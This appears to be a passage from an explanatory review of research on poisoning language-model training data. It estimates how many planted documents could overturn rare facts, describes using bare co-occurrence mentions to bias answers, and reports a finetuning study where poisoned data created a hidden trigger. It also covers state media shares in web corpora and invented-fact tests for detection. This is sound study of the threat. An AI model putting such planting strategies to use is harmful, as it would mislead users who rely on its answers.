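Adding clean text to poisoned training data can make the poison work rather than dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on a small model by themselves, but created a hidden trigger when combined with clean, contrasting examples. They studied finetuning and behaviours such as answering in German, not facts.

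### The arithmetic of overturning a rare fact

The table uses Kang and Choi's counts to compare 300 hypothetical planted documents with the number of documents that link each subject to the right answer. The planted documents all reach the training text and link a subject to the same wrong answer. The number 300 is only an illustration, close to the 250 and 256 in the experiments above.

| Fact | Documents with the right answer | 300 planted documents as a multiple | Planted share of the combined total |
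|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Abe died in Kyoto | 14 | 21 times | 96% |
| Tim Mitchell was born in Detroit | 19 | 16 times | 94% |
| *La Promesse* was created in Belgium | 87 | 3.4 times | 78% |
| Were Ilu is in Ethiopia | 129 | 2.3 times | 70% |
| Nokia owns Bell Labs | 1,744 | 0.17 times | 15% |

A few hundred planted documents would far outnumber the 19 that link Tim Mitchell to Detroit but would be far fewer than the 1,744 that link Bell Labs to Nokia. This comparison does not measure the effect of planting documents. GPT-J already got all five of these facts wrong without any planted text, so the counts cannot show how many documents it would take to change a correct answer.

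The counts also mix statements with passing mentions. Kandpal and colleagues found that about a third of such documents contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, roughly six documents would state where Tim Mitchell was born, and about 580 would state who owns Bell Labs. Three hundred explicit false statements would outnumber the documents stating Mitchell's birthplace by about 50 to one, but would be only about half as many as those stating who owns Bell Labs. So if explicit statements matter most, the Bell Labs fact is less secure than the table suggests.

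Other evidence suggests that outnumbering the truth is not enough. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents per false claim, which is more than 100 times the Tim Mitchell count and also more than the Bell Labs count. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well, so the number of exposures may matter more than the number of separate documents. Both counts come from The Pile, and current training collections are much larger, so they probably contain more documents about both Tim Mitchell and Bell Labs.

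Few people ask about facts that are rare in the training text, which limits what anyone would gain by changing what a model learns about them. The exceptions are rare facts that matter a great deal to a few people, such as an obscure drug interaction or a local candidate's record.

### Whether mentions alone could mislead

In most of these experiments, the planted text asserted the false claim or expressed the planted preference. Someone trying to exploit co-occurrence bias could avoid false claims. To make models name player B as the winner, they would publish previews, interviews and profiles that mention B and the tournament together, and a filter for false statements would not remove these texts.

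The closest test comes from Tian and Rizoiu's study of the Australian bushfires. They wrote passages that varied the number of people and the wording separately. Some passages said police had made arrests for arson, while others said people faced charges over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Both wordings connect the fires with crime and police action, but only the first asserts arrests for arson.

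Models trained on the arrest wording asserted such arrests in 58.3% of their responses when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave the inflated number, 183. Models trained on the other wording never did so, even when the passages gave the inflated number. The models had evidently learned the relation in the text as well as the topic. However, each percentage is based on only 12 responses. The passages about charges also stated a relation, which could have kept the models from asserting a different one, whereas a preview of a tennis final states no result.

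Slocum and colleagues also revised poor documents that supported a false claim only vaguely and sometimes contradicted the story behind it. The model adopted the claim much more strongly when the revised documents stated it more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

The experiments on knowledge overshadowing suggest the opposite, since they produced false answers without any false text. Many accurate articles about B's earlier victories might also produce false answers. But those articles would say that B won *something*, so they would not be bare mentions.

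Researchers could settle the question by further training copies of an open model on the reports of A's victory. Some copies would also get previews about B, others previews about other players, and others false statements that B won. Comparing the first two groups would show whether mentions of B are enough to cause the error, and comparing the first and third would show how many mentions have the same effect as one false statement.

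### The evidence about deployed models

The experiments all used research models or simulated attacks. Tian and Rizoiu say they are not suggesting that any deployed model was trained on the Facebook posts they studied. News of such work can obscure this. For example, NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, says the medical study injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the study's abstract describes a simulated attack on a public dataset.

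Governments publish text that ends up in training collections. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media articles in FineWeb, a filtered web collection made for training language models. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 0.19% of the English pages crawled in 2025, but 7.8% of all Belarusian pages and 17.8% of all Uyghur pages. In both of those languages, about 60% of the state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control, which is roughly 5% of all Belarusian pages and 10% of all Uyghur pages.

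A government's share of the training text can also grow without anyone planting text, because losing reliable pages can raise it as effectively as adding propaganda. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers starting to block web crawlers.

Two findings are relevant to whether this changes what models answer. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and others in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) cites research showing that models tend to be more pro-government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Both findings concern attitudes rather than particular facts. Neither shows that anyone set out to poison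 a model, because a government writing for its own citizens may influence a model without intending to.

At least one developer has taken precautions, filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training text for an open multilingual model, a step it believes nobody had taken before (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). The developer argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so Russian-language web text presents one side far more often than the other. The filtering shows that the developer took the risk seriously, but not that propaganda had already altered another model.

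Audits of chatbots with search cannot show whether published text changes what models learn in training, because a false answer may come from a page the chatbot has just read. A better test would publish a harmless invented fact and ask about it with search turned off. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant such facts in their own training text to see which ones survive. Outsiders could use an invented fact like Heritage Pie, which Cui and colleagues designed so that anyone can test for it by asking a model questions. Germain's hot dog ranking has accidentally created a similar test. If a future model names Germain as a champion hot dog eater with search turned off, it will have learned this from published text during training, even though much of that text says the story is false.
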